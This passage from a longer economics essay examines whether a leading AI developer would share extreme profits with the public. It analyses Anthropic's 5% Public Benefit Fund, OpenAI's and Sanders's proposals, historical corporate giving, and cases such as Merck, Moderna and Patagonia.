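In October 2026 Anthropic said it would set aside 5% of its shares for public purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit holds about 25% of OpenAI, but it received those shares in exchange for an older claim, and Anthropic had no such claim to settle. How much outsiders will benefit from Anthropic's gift depends on terms that the company has mostly not published. For now, the shares are meant to go to a company that Anthropic owns.

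### How a gift of shares differs from a gift of profits

Suppose the imagined company, which earns $1 trillion a year and is worth $20 trillion, gives away 5% of one year's profit. The gift costs its owners $50 billion, and the next year's board can decide to give nothing. Now suppose the company instead issues new shares to an independent charity, equal to 5% of the enlarged company. The existing owners immediately lose about $1 trillion of value, and an investor who held 10% of the company now holds 9.5%. The charity gets 5% of every later dividend without the board having to approve another gift, and its shares double in value if the company does.

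Shares also have value before a company makes any profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a promise of 5% of its operating profit would have paid nothing for that quarter. At Anthropic's November listing price, 5% of its shares was worth about $70 billion.

A company that owes part of its profit to a charity gains by reporting less profit, which is one of the main weaknesses of a windfall clause. It can't easily reduce the value of a charity's shares without hurting its other shareholders too. (The people in control could still enrich themselves through salaries or side deals, and the charity would then need a good lawyer.)

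The drawback is that the charity's money depends on one company. Selling early reduces that risk but gives up the charity's claim on a later windfall. The charity may end up with very little if it keeps its shares and a rival wins the race.

A company could give the public non-voting shares like those Anthropic's business partners hold. It would then share its wealth while still making all the decisions about its AI.

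### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, about a month before the company went public. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could then add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, which the company did not disclose at the time.

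Only the 5% is a commitment. The increases are at the board's discretion, so a future board could decline all of them without breaking any promise.

Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". It named AI's effect on workers as one concern, which it had already committed $200 million to studying. The fund may not use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations in any country, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Elon Musk responded by recommending that the shares go directly to the public.

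The farmer in Malawi could belong to one of those populations, or she could get nothing. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told the Associated Press that it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract" (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games".

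### What a tenfold or hundredfold rise would add

The size of the increases depends on how one reads "every 50% increase". If each 50% counts from the last threshold, a company that starts at $100 would pass thresholds at $150, $225, $337.50 and so on. If each 50% counts from the original baseline, the thresholds would be $150, $200, $250 and so on.

| Value compared with the baseline | Fund's stake if the steps compound | Fund's stake if they don't |
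|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |
| 100 times | 27% | 401% |

If the steps compound, the number of steps is the logarithm of the rise divided by the logarithm of 1.5, rounded down. A tenfold rise has five full steps, which add 10 percentage points to the original 5. A hundredfold rise has 11, which add 22 points.

If the steps did not compound, the fund would get more than the whole company at 25 times the baseline, so Anthropic presumably means them to compound, unless there is a cap it has not mentioned. Press reports do not settle the question. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the steps count from the listing price of $83 a share and puts the next threshold at about $124.50, which fits both readings. The readings first differ at the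 following step, which would come at about $187 if the steps compound and at $166 if they do not.

In October, Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance, structure and thresholds in the following months, but it does not appear to have published the full terms by the time it listed. Anthropic says only that the structure "increases the stake as the company grows" in the summary of the announcement on its news page.

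If Anthropic grew from $1.5 trillion, its value at listing including employees' stock options, to the $20 trillion of the imagined company, it would pass six thresholds. If the steps compound and the board grants every one, the fund would then hold 17% of the company, worth $3.4 trillion. If the company paid out its whole $1 trillion annual profit, the fund would receive $170 billion a year, or about $21 for each person in the world.

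If gains were extreme, the fund would receive a smaller share of them than the nonprofit would have under OpenAI's old cap on investor returns, which gave the nonprofit almost everything above a certain level. Between a tenfold and a hundredfold rise in value, the fund would gain about 28% of the increase.

### A fund that Anthropic owns

The fund is to be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. This affects how dilution is calculated, because a company that issues shares to its own subsidiary has not yet given anything away.

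If a company with 95 shares worth $1 each issues five more to a subsidiary it wholly owns, the outside shareholders still own the entire company, since they own the parent and the parent owns the subsidiary. If the subsidiary then gives its five shares to a charity, outsiders hold 100 shares worth 95 cents each, and the original shareholders have lost $4.75 in total. Much the same happens if the subsidiary sells the shares and donates the cash.

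So value leaves Anthropic's control only when the fund transfers shares or money to somebody else. Until then, the 5% is closer to a reserve that the company has earmarked for public use. The commitment may still matter a great deal, because breaking such a prominent promise would be embarrassing and the fund's rules could make it hard to use the shares for anything else. But Anthropic has not said whether it can revoke the commitment, who will run the fund, or how much the fund must spend each year.

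An independent charity with the same shares would have its own directors, who could take Anthropic to court. A state attorney general could also step in to protect its assets, as Delaware's and California's did with OpenAI. The farmer has no claim on a subsidiary of a for-profit company, and the subsidiary probably has neither of these protections unless its terms create some kind of charitable trust.

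Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies stock market listings, told the Associated Press that the money for donations might come from selling shares or from future dividends. Dividends could be many years away. Selling will probably take time too, because the fund holds nearly 850 million shares, compared with 980 million in the whole public offering, and selling that many at once would push the price down. If the fund gave away 5% of its value each year, roughly what American private foundations must, it would give away about $4 billion a year at the share price soon after the listing.

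### The founders' pledge and the employee match

Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. That figure combines the fund with money that belongs to other people.

- **The founders' pledge.** The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, which is more than the fund's shares were worth.
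- **Employees' donations.** About half of the staff have joined a scheme in which they pledge shares to charities of their choice, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports. TechCrunch estimated these pledges at about $23 billion.
- **The company's match.** Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for one for newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, worth about $53 billion on TechCrunch's estimate.

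The founders are pledging shares they already own, so their pledge costs the other shareholders nothing and is not evidence that a company will share at its investors' expense. But the people who control this company say they want to keep only a fifth of their fortunes, which counts against the idea that those in charge will always find more to consume. They may not follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

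The match does come at other shareholders' expense, and it has attracted much less attention than the fund. It may also be the firmer promise, because Anthropic owes it on pledges that particular employees have already made, and the company's prospectus counts the shares as reserved. The longer-serving staff with the three-to-one match presumably joined when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. If so, the match resembles a windfall clause that came due. The promise cost Anthropic little when it was made and helped to attract staff, and it has grown into an obligation of tens of billions of dollars.

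The match also shows how much the use of the money depends on who picks the recipients. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Some of those organisations work on global health and could well help people in Malawi, while others work on animal welfare or the risks of AI. The public has no part in choosing these uses of the money, though they may be excellent ones.

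None of this will happen quickly, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor recommends a grant, so working charities may not receive the money for years. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, pointed out that philanthropic money is hard to spend well.

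### Stockholder approval and the price of the listing

It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. UA.News wrote after the listing that the fund had "received" its 5%, while KSL wrote that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" the shares. If the question now goes to a general vote, the founders can decide it because they hold 50.1% of the votes.

Investors knew about the plan when they bought, which is why Ritter thought the early announcement was useful. They still paid more than Anthropic had first proposed, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

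A gift of 5% should in theory lower the share price by about 5%. If investors treated the fund's shares as already given away, they might have paid about $87 without the gift, instead of $83. The record doesn't show a difference that small because estimates of the company's value changed much more. In early October, prospective buyers thought up to $2 trillion was fair, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. After seeing the company's finances later that month, they lowered their maximum to about $1.5 trillion. Some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply in early November.

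Anthropic's 5% figure seems to be based on most of the shares it expects to issue. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that the listing price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares outstanding, and about $1.5 trillion with stock options and similar securities included. The fund's 850 million shares are about 6% of the shares outstanding and a little under 5% of the total that includes those securities.

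Anthropic announced a gift on this scale and still raised more money in its listing than any company before it, which weakens the argument that investors will deny capital to a generous company. But investors wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic had for sale, and a company struggling to raise money might find them much less tolerant. Investors may also have reasoned that a fund inside the company, whose board controls every increase, was unlikely to cost them much. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

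### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's plans for giving the public shares, including its proposed Public Wealth Fund, rely on governments. OpenAI also proposed that each leading developer contribute a 5% stake.

At late-2026 valuations, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $65 billion, and 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $63 billion if it achieved the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking. Together, the two stakes would provide a one-time payment of about $375 to each of roughly 340 million Americans, or about $16 to everyone in the world. A national fund would presumably pay only Americans, leaving people in other countries with nothing.

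If every AI developer gave the public a 5% stake, rather than just one, investors could not avoid the cost by moving to a less generous rival. Making a windfall clause depend on joint adoption had the same purpose. The plan would be harder to apply to companies such as Google, whose AI is part of a much larger business. A stake in the whole company would include a share of its large advertising revenue, and a stake in only the AI division would be hard to value.

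If a law required AI companies to give the public shares, doing so would not count as voluntary sharing, even if OpenAI had asked for the law. Asking would still be some evidence of willingness to share, since companies more often lobby against such measures. But OpenAI gives up nothing until it transfers the shares, and it might expect rivals to give up at least as much.

### An offer made under threat of a 50% stake

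Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require AI companies to give the public a 50% stake, ten times what OpenAI suggested and what Anthropic has committed. A company that did this by issuing new shares would have to double its total number of shares, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so at that value its existing owners would lose about $650 billion.

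The two approaches have been discussed together. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had met Sanders to talk about a plan for a public wealth fund to hold shares in companies like OpenAI. In the same week, Dario Amodei wrote that the key challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

An offer of 5% is voluntary in the sense used so far, because no law in force requires it, but it could still be a response to the bill. Suppose Anthropic's directors cared only about their shareholders. Giving away 5% would cost $65 billion and the bill would cost about $650 billion, so the gift would pay for itself if it made the bill roughly 10 percentage points less likely to pass. If the bill had only a 3% chance of passing to begin with, the gift could not lower that chance enough to pay for itself.

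When the threat of the bill is serious, premise 3 of the argument that firms will keep the gains fails, because sharing raises the company's value to its shareholders. Directors who act as premise 2 requires will then share. But they would share only enough to stop the bill, which could be far less than the public would have received under it.

Outsiders have no good way to tell how much of Anthropic's commitment comes from conviction and how much from politics, though probably both played a part. The match for employees' donations looks more like a recruitment policy than an answer to Congress, and the founders' pledge does nothing to reduce what a 50% stake would cost other shareholders. The fund is easier to explain as a response to political pressure, and if that explanation is right, its structure is a concern. Shares already given to an independent charity stay there when the threat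 from Congress passes. Shares held in a subsidiary might stay too, but a board that no longer feared Congress could stop approving the extra 2%.

### Letting the public buy

In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, private companies would develop AGI under government rules, with stronger corporate governance than usual. People all over the world, as well as governments, could buy shares in these companies, which would not have to give any away. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it more practical than the alternatives, especially if AGI is coming soon, because stock markets and company law already exist. It would also let foreigners invest, whereas a government that built AGI in a national project could keep the benefits within its own country.

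The value of this to a poor person depends on when she buys. An equal share of the imagined company, one part in eight billion, would cost $2,500 when the company is worth $20 trillion, which is several years' income for an average person in Malawi. When Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion, an equal share of it cost about $160. If the farmer had bought one then, and Anthropic had become the imagined company without issuing more shares, she would own a claim to $125 of profit a year.

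She would have had to find $160 and a broker, and to guess that this company would win. She would also have risked losing that money, a risk people don't take when they are given shares. On the first day of trading, investors who got shares in the offering paid $83 and were up 17% by the close, but those who bought when trading opened paid $111.50 and were down 13%.

A government can buy shares for its citizens. Norway does this through its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue and owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Malawi has no comparable fund. If Norway's fund held 1.5% of the imagined company and the company paid out all its profit, the fund would receive $15 billion a year, or about $2,700 for each Norwegian.

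The model also depends on governments not seizing the shares. Bostrom wants to reduce that risk because foreigners will not buy a stake that another country's legislature may take from them. Sanders's bill would halve a foreign pension fund's stake as well as a billionaire founder's. A large compulsory stake for Americans could therefore make it harder to spread ownership to the rest of the world, unless the government paid the existing owners or shared the proceeds abroad.

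### Are shareholders already the public?

One reply to the whole argument is that shareholders are ordinary people, so a company that enriches them is already sharing. This is partly true in the United States. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58% of families owned stock, many of them only through retirement accounts. Teachers and nurses own parts of most large companies through their pensions.

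Most of these holdings are small. Bostrom attributes 54% of publicly traded stock to the richest 1% of Americans, while the poorer half owns about 1% by the Federal Reserve's estimates. If Americans owned all of an AI company in those proportions and it paid a $100 billion dividend, the richest 1% would receive about $16,000 each and the poorer half about $6 each.

Seven people hold about a tenth of Anthropic, so in one respect its ownership is more concentrated than the stock market's. Pension funds and index funds, which buy shares in every large company, will spread the rest more widely as they add Anthropic, but only among people who have savings to invest.

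Worldwide figures on share ownership are much less reliable, but figures on wealth give a rough upper limit. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2% of all wealth. Much of what poor people own is housing, land and livestock, so they probably own less than 2% of the stock market. Even at 2%, they would receive $2 billion of that $100 billion dividend, or 50 cents each. If it were divided equally among everyone, each person would get $12.50.

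## What companies have done with large gains and costly promises

American companies give about 1% of their pre-tax profit to charity, and that share has not grown with their profits. A few companies have given up far more. In most of those cases, either the company had no outside shareholders or someone outside it had insisted.

### The usual share of profit

American companies gave 1.1% of their pre-tax profit to charity in 2024, according to Purpose Possible's *What We Learned from the 2025 Giving USA Report* (2025). That year the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, spent $942.5 billion buying back their own shares and paid $629.6 billion in dividends, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q4 2024 Buybacks Increase 7.4%* (2025). Those payments to shareholders were about 37 times what all American companies gave to charity and, if the 1.1% figure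 is right, roughly 40% of those companies' pre-tax profit.

Corporate giving reached $43.67 billion in 2025, only 0.5% more than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). S&P 500 companies paid shareholders $825.4 billion through buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, 15% more than in the same months of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐！标普500成分股今年至今宣布回购规模达1.59万亿美元 创历史新高* (2026). Alphabet and Meta reduced their buybacks and spent the money on AI instead.

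A typical large company gives less than these totals suggest. *Corporate social investments are shifting* (Stobbe, 2026) estimates that the median company in a survey of large firms gave 0.39% of its pre-tax profit in tax-deductible gifts in 2025. Just over half the companies gave less than in 2024, while the top quarter gave more. A few big donors probably account for much of the national total.

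At these rates, the imagined company with a profit of $1 trillion would give away between $3.9 billion and $11 billion a year. The illustrative windfall clause would require about $9 billion, so at this level of profit the company would have to give little more than companies ordinarily do.

### What happens when profits rise

Companies gave a larger share of their profits to charity in the 1980s. Conference Board figures in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Share of Company Profits Given to Charity Drops From 2.4% to 1.1%* (1999) show that the share fell from 2.4% in 1986 to 1.1% in 1997. Slate (2013) puts the 1986 peak at 2.1% and the 2012 share at about 0.8%. According to Voronoi, the share was 1.03% in 2023, after profits had risen by nearly 400% in four decades.

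Suppose profits rose from $100 to $500 while the share given away fell from 2.1% to 1.03%. Giving would rise from $2.10 to $5.15, so companies would have donated less than one cent of each extra dollar. (The peak year exaggerates the decline a little. Congress cut the main corporate tax rate from 46% to 34% in 1986, so companies had a reason to make gifts before the deduction lost value.)

Companies tend to give away a larger share of their profits when earnings are poor, as Slate notes, presumably because they cut their gifts more slowly than their profits fall. A sudden jump in profit should therefore lower the share at first. In one year of record profits in the late 1990s, even total contributions fell, a drop the Conference Board attributed largely to mergers, according to PRovoke Media.

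More recently, corporate giving grew by 60% between 2020 and 2025, or by almost 30% after inflation (Fortune, 2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Citizenship in Transition* (2025) attributes a 6% real increase in 2024 to strong profits and rising share prices. So companies give more money when they earn more, but not a larger share of their earnings.

Stobbe also finds that giving has stayed flat as a percentage of revenue for two decades. If that pattern holds, a company whose profit margin rises sharply, as an AI developer's might, will give away a smaller share of its profit. For example, if a company gives 0.1% of its revenue and its margin rises from 10% to 50%, its giving falls from 1% of profit to 0.2%.

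### Gifts that follow politicians

Some corporate giving resembles lobbying. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) matched the tax returns of large American companies' charitable foundations with the companies' lobbying disclosures and the committee seats of members of Congress. When a member's committees began to cover more of the issues a company lobbied on, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. The study compares the same company and district over time, so a company's long-standing ties to a place cannot explain the increase.

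Giving to a district also fell after its representative left Congress, but it later recovered. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant as a similar charity without one.

Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much corporate charity is political by comparing it with the campaign money that companies channel through political action committees. A 10% increase in the number of issues linking a company to a member of Congress was associated with about 6.4% more campaign money but only 0.4% more charity. If campaign money is entirely political, and politically motivated charity responds just as strongly, about 6.3% of corporate charity is political. In 2014 that would have been $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what the committees gave to candidates.

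The estimate depends on that second assumption, and other versions of the analysis give figures as high as 15.9%. Even the highest estimate leaves most corporate giving unexplained, and the remainder could be generosity, advertising or something else.

*Hall of Mirrors*, a later paper by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), found that nonprofits became more likely to comment on a proposed federal rule after receiving money from a company that had commented on it, and that their comments tended to resemble the company's. An AI company facing a new tax would have similar reasons to fund groups whose opinions matter in Washington. Gifts made for this purpose would probably not reach the farmer in Malawi, who is not represented in Congress.

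### Gifts that serve managers

*Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2014) studied giving by Fortune 500 companies between 1997 and 2006. About two in three gave to charities connected with their chief executive. Companies gave more when the chief executive had more ties to charities, and less when he or she owned more of the shares.

Congress cut the tax on dividends in 2003, which allowed a further test because it gave executives who owned shares a stronger reason to pay dividends instead of making gifts. Each $1 million reduction in giving afterwards was associated with at least $6.4 million more in dividends, so most of the money for the extra dividends must have come from elsewhere.

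Investors seemed to dislike the gifts. When a company moved from the median level of giving to the 75th percentile, investors valued an extra dollar of its cash 8.1 cents less. The drop was more than twice as large at companies without independent boards. Share prices also fell by an average of 0.87% over the three days around a company's first disclosure of donations linked to its executives and directors.

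Directors may benefit too. *Agency Problems* found that 69% of the causes companies supported overlapped with their independent directors' charitable interests, and that this overlap was associated with higher chief executive pay than the usual factors would predict. *Paying by Donating* (Cai, Xu and Yang, 2016) found that donations to charities connected with independent directors are large and mostly go unnoticed because companies do not have to disclose them.

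These are correlations, except perhaps for the tax test, and executives with ties to charities may differ in other ways. But the findings count against premise 4, which holds that directors do what is best for shareholders. Managers give away shareholders' money when they care about the cause, at least in modest amounts. The people in charge also choose who receives it, so the outcome for everyone else depends on what those people care about.

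### Merck's free drug and the price of HIV treatment

River blindness is a parasitic disease, spread by blackflies, that causes severe itching and can cause blindness. In the late 1970s William Campbell, a scientist at the American drug company Merck, suspected that ivermectin, which Merck was developing for livestock, would also work against river blindness in humans. Trials in Africa in the early 1980s showed that he was right. The patients could not afford the drug, and Merck could not persuade governments or aid agencies to buy it for them.

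In October 1987 Merck's chief executive, Roy Vagelos, announced that the company would donate ivermectin for river blindness to anyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it. Merck has kept the promise for almost four decades. In 2025 Niger became the first African country to receive World Health Organization verification that it had eliminated the disease.

Merck lost few sales by giving the drug away, because there was hardly anyone to sell it to. The company had to pay to make and ship the pills, but it already earned good money from ivermectin for animals and made a total profit of about $900 million in 1987. Vagelos worried about the morale of the scientists who had developed the drug, and later said the programme had helped Merck to recruit. Nobody was threatening the company, though withholding a drug known to prevent blindness would have been embarrassing.

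Merck behaved differently over HIV. In 2000 a year of combination treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient in rich countries, and most Africans with the virus had no access to it. That May, Merck and four other companies offered discounts to poor countries through a United Nations programme, but few patients benefited at first. At the time, Merck was also one of 39 drug companies suing South Africa over a law that would let the government obtain cheaper medicines.

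In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs, offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a year's treatment for $350. In March the South African case came to court amid worldwide protests. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb cut their African prices again that month, and the companies that had sued dropped the case in April. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poor countries, could buy a year of a better treatment for less than $45.

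Lower prices in Africa would have cost the companies little directly, since the whole continent accounted for roughly 1% of world drug sales. The larger risk was to their sales in rich countries, where cheap pills might be resold and patients might ask why they were paying 30 times as much. Merck had no rich-country market to protect for ivermectin as a river blindness treatment, which probably explains much of why it behaved differently. An AI company that sells the same system everywhere would be closer to the HIV case.

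### Three prices for a Covid vaccine

AstraZeneca agreed in 2020 to make no profit during the pandemic on the Covid vaccine developed at Oxford University, and never to profit from it in poor countries. A Belgian minister briefly published the European Union's prices that December. A dose cost €1.78 from AstraZeneca, €12 from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, and $18 from Moderna.

The difference between AstraZeneca's price and Pfizer's comes to about €3 billion on the EU's order of 300 million doses. AstraZeneca might not have been able to charge as much as Pfizer, because its vaccine worked less well in trials and later turned out to cause rare blood clots. AstraZeneca and its partners supplied more than two billion doses in 2021. AstraZeneca's own vaccine sales that year were about $4 billion, compared with about $37 billion for Pfizer.

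AstraZeneca agreed to forgo profits partly because Oxford, which owned the vaccine, wanted a partner that would make it widely available without profiting from the pandemic. The company had little experience with vaccines, and it gained a product and a great deal of goodwill by accepting. In November 2021 it began taking modest profits on new orders but kept its no-profit price for poor countries. The World Health Organization did not end the global emergency until May 2023.

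Pfizer refused government money for developing its vaccine and argued that companies need large rewards to take such risks. It charged richer countries more and offered the poorest ones a not-for-profit price. Moderna relied heavily on public money and on work with government scientists to develop its vaccine, but its public funders did not require it to sell the vaccine at cost.

Moderna, one of the clearest recent examples of a sudden windfall, lost about $750 million in 2020 and earned $12.2 billion in 2021. It spent about $4.2 billion buying back its own shares over 2021 and 2022. In October 2020 it promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but in March 2022 it limited that promise to 92 poorer countries. This behavior fits the argument that firms will keep the gains, though Moderna also had to pay for research into other vaccines.

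### Google's 1% and the Patagonia transfer

When Google went public in 2004, its founders told investors they intended to devote about 1% of the company's equity and profits, "in some form", to philanthropy. They hoped the resulting institution might one day do more good than Google itself. No law or campaign required this promise. The founders controlled the company's votes, so they could have kept it whatever other shareholders thought.

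In 2005 Google said it would contribute the value of three million shares, then worth about $900 million, over up to 20 years. It did most of this work through Google.org, a division that could also invest in businesses and lobby. If Google had given three million shares to an independent charity that kept them, share splits would have turned them into 120 million shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the end of 2024.

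Google.org has never approached the size of Google. In 2017 Google promised $1 billion in grants over five years, about 0.35% of the roughly $285 billion that its parent, Alphabet, earned before tax from 2018 to 2022. Google also gives nonprofits free advertising and staff time, and with these included it may well have met the 1% target. Because of the words "in some form", no one can say that Google broke its promise, and the company could count products that cost it much less than their list price.

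Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is also inside the company. Experts quoted by Boston 25 News say that because the fund is a limited liability company, it is exempt from the 5% spending rule for private foundations and has to disclose less. It can also pay individuals directly, which an ordinary American charity could not do in the same way. Anthropic gets a tax deduction only when the shares reach a public charity, which gives it some reason to pass them on. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, saw the announcement as a statement of what Anthropic means to do later, not something it has already done.

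In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the American outdoor clothing maker Patagonia, and his family gave away the whole company, worth about $3 billion. A trust received all the voting shares, which were 2% of the total, and a nonprofit that campaigns on the environment received the rest. The profit Patagonia does not reinvest, about $100 million a year at the time, goes to the nonprofit as dividends.

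The family paid about $17.5 million in gift tax on the voting shares and got no deduction for the others. They also avoided perhaps several hundred million dollars in capital gains tax that they would have owed if they had sold the company, but a taxed sale would still have left them much richer than giving it away. Patagonia had already donated 1% of its sales for decades, so its customers and staff probably expected further giving, but nobody forced the family to give away the company.

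Patagonia is strong evidence that some owners will give up nearly everything and hand over control. But the family owned all the shares, and nobody else bore the cost, so the case is little evidence of what directors would do when they answer to outside investors, as those of a leading AI developer usually do.

### How AI developers have kept their safety promises

AI developers have made many voluntary promises about safety. These help show whether a company's promises last, but not how generous the company is.

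In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

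The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, and all scored at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

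A company scored zero if it published no adequate evidence, even if it had acted on the commitment. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and with one exception the commitments did not oblige them to publish what they had done. A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since it may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, suit each company's business and allow outsiders to check them.

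The eighth commitment comes closest to a promise to share the gains. Companies promised to support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help students and workers benefit from AI. But the commitment set no amounts, so a company could meet it with one small programme.

Anthropic's promise to pause was far more specific and potentially far more expensive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

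Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's reasons may be sincere and even correct. But it knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it dropped the promise when pausing had become much more expensive. It could do so because the policy was its own and no outsider had a right to enforce it. A company that had promised to share its profits could make the same argument, saying that rivals would gain ground if it paid. If the promise were a contract with an independent charity, the charity could refuse to release the company, and shares the charity already held would be even harder to take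 back.

Merck's donation lasted longer without a contract. Its cost stayed manageable, no competitor gained from it, and stopping it would have put identifiable people at risk of blindness. A $209 billion payment under a windfall clause would have few of these advantages, although its recipients might become just as identifiable once the money began to arrive.

### From ordinary profits to $1 trillion

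Judging by the corporate giving figures, American companies together earned about $3.9 trillion before tax in 2024. The imagined company alone would earn about a quarter of that. If it gave away 1.1% of its profit, or $11 billion, total American corporate giving would rise by about a quarter, while the company's owners would keep about 99% of the profit before tax.

This forecast is reasonable for a company that has widely held shares, has made no unusual promises and treats giving as one item in its budget. It is less useful for companies like Anthropic, whose Public Benefit Fund and matched donations already amount to several per cent of its shares. It may also be wrong for a company facing a serious threat of higher taxes, because the HIV case suggests that companies can change their prices within weeks under strong enough pressure.

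These cases are a poor guide to how often companies make large gifts. People remember Merck and Patagonia because they were unusual, and hardly anyone records the companies that considered a large gift and decided against it. Merck and AstraZeneca also gave away products that cost little to make, while a company giving cash gives up a dollar for every dollar the recipient gets. Cheap access to AI might therefore resemble the medicine cases more than a cash donation would.

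None of these companies made a profit close to 1% of world output. Moderna's windfall was about an eightieth of the imagined company's annual profit, and it came when Moderna still had an obvious use for the money in developing new products. The record therefore has no example of directors deciding what to do with a profit too large to invest.

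## Whether the gains would be large, and whether size makes giving cheap

Premise 1 is that the company that develops transformative AI captures gains large enough to matter to everyone else. Premise 5 is that the company will behave no differently when those gains become extreme. Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create, but even a small share of the value of transformative AI could be enormous. Premise 5 fits companies better than it fits their owners, because a very rich person can fund a great deal with money he would hardly miss.

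### How much innovators have kept

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that American companies keep as profit only a tiny fraction of the benefit their innovations bring to society. An earlier version of his study put the fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus used figures for the whole economy because nobody has a list of what every invention was worth. Productivity growth shows roughly how much innovation has cut production costs. If innovators had kept most of that saving, profits would have been far above the normal return on capital, but they were only slightly above it. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the saving at first, and that rivals' copying then shrinks this profit by about 20% a year.

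For example, an invention might save society $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third, and so on. If a dollar now is worth as much as $1.10 next year, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 today, a little over 2% of the whole saving, which is worth about $1,100.

This is an average for the whole economy, and a company with a strong patent or no close rival can keep much more. A company that keeps only a small share of the value it creates can also make a very large profit. If the imagined company earns $1 trillion a year by keeping 2.2% of the value its AI creates, that value must be about $45 trillion a year, more than a third of the world's current output. Other people would get the remaining $44 trillion without anyone deciding to share it.

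Any value that AI developers fail to capture might not go to the people who need it most. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite Nordhaus for the view that most of the profit from a new technology goes to the owners of whatever complements it. They give the example of railways, which did more for people who traded goods than for railway owners. The equivalent for AI could be companies that own power stations or data centres. An AI developer could then capture little of the value while a farmer in Malawi still received very little.

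### Prices and followers in 2026

Competition is already strong. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so any company with enough computers can sell access to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

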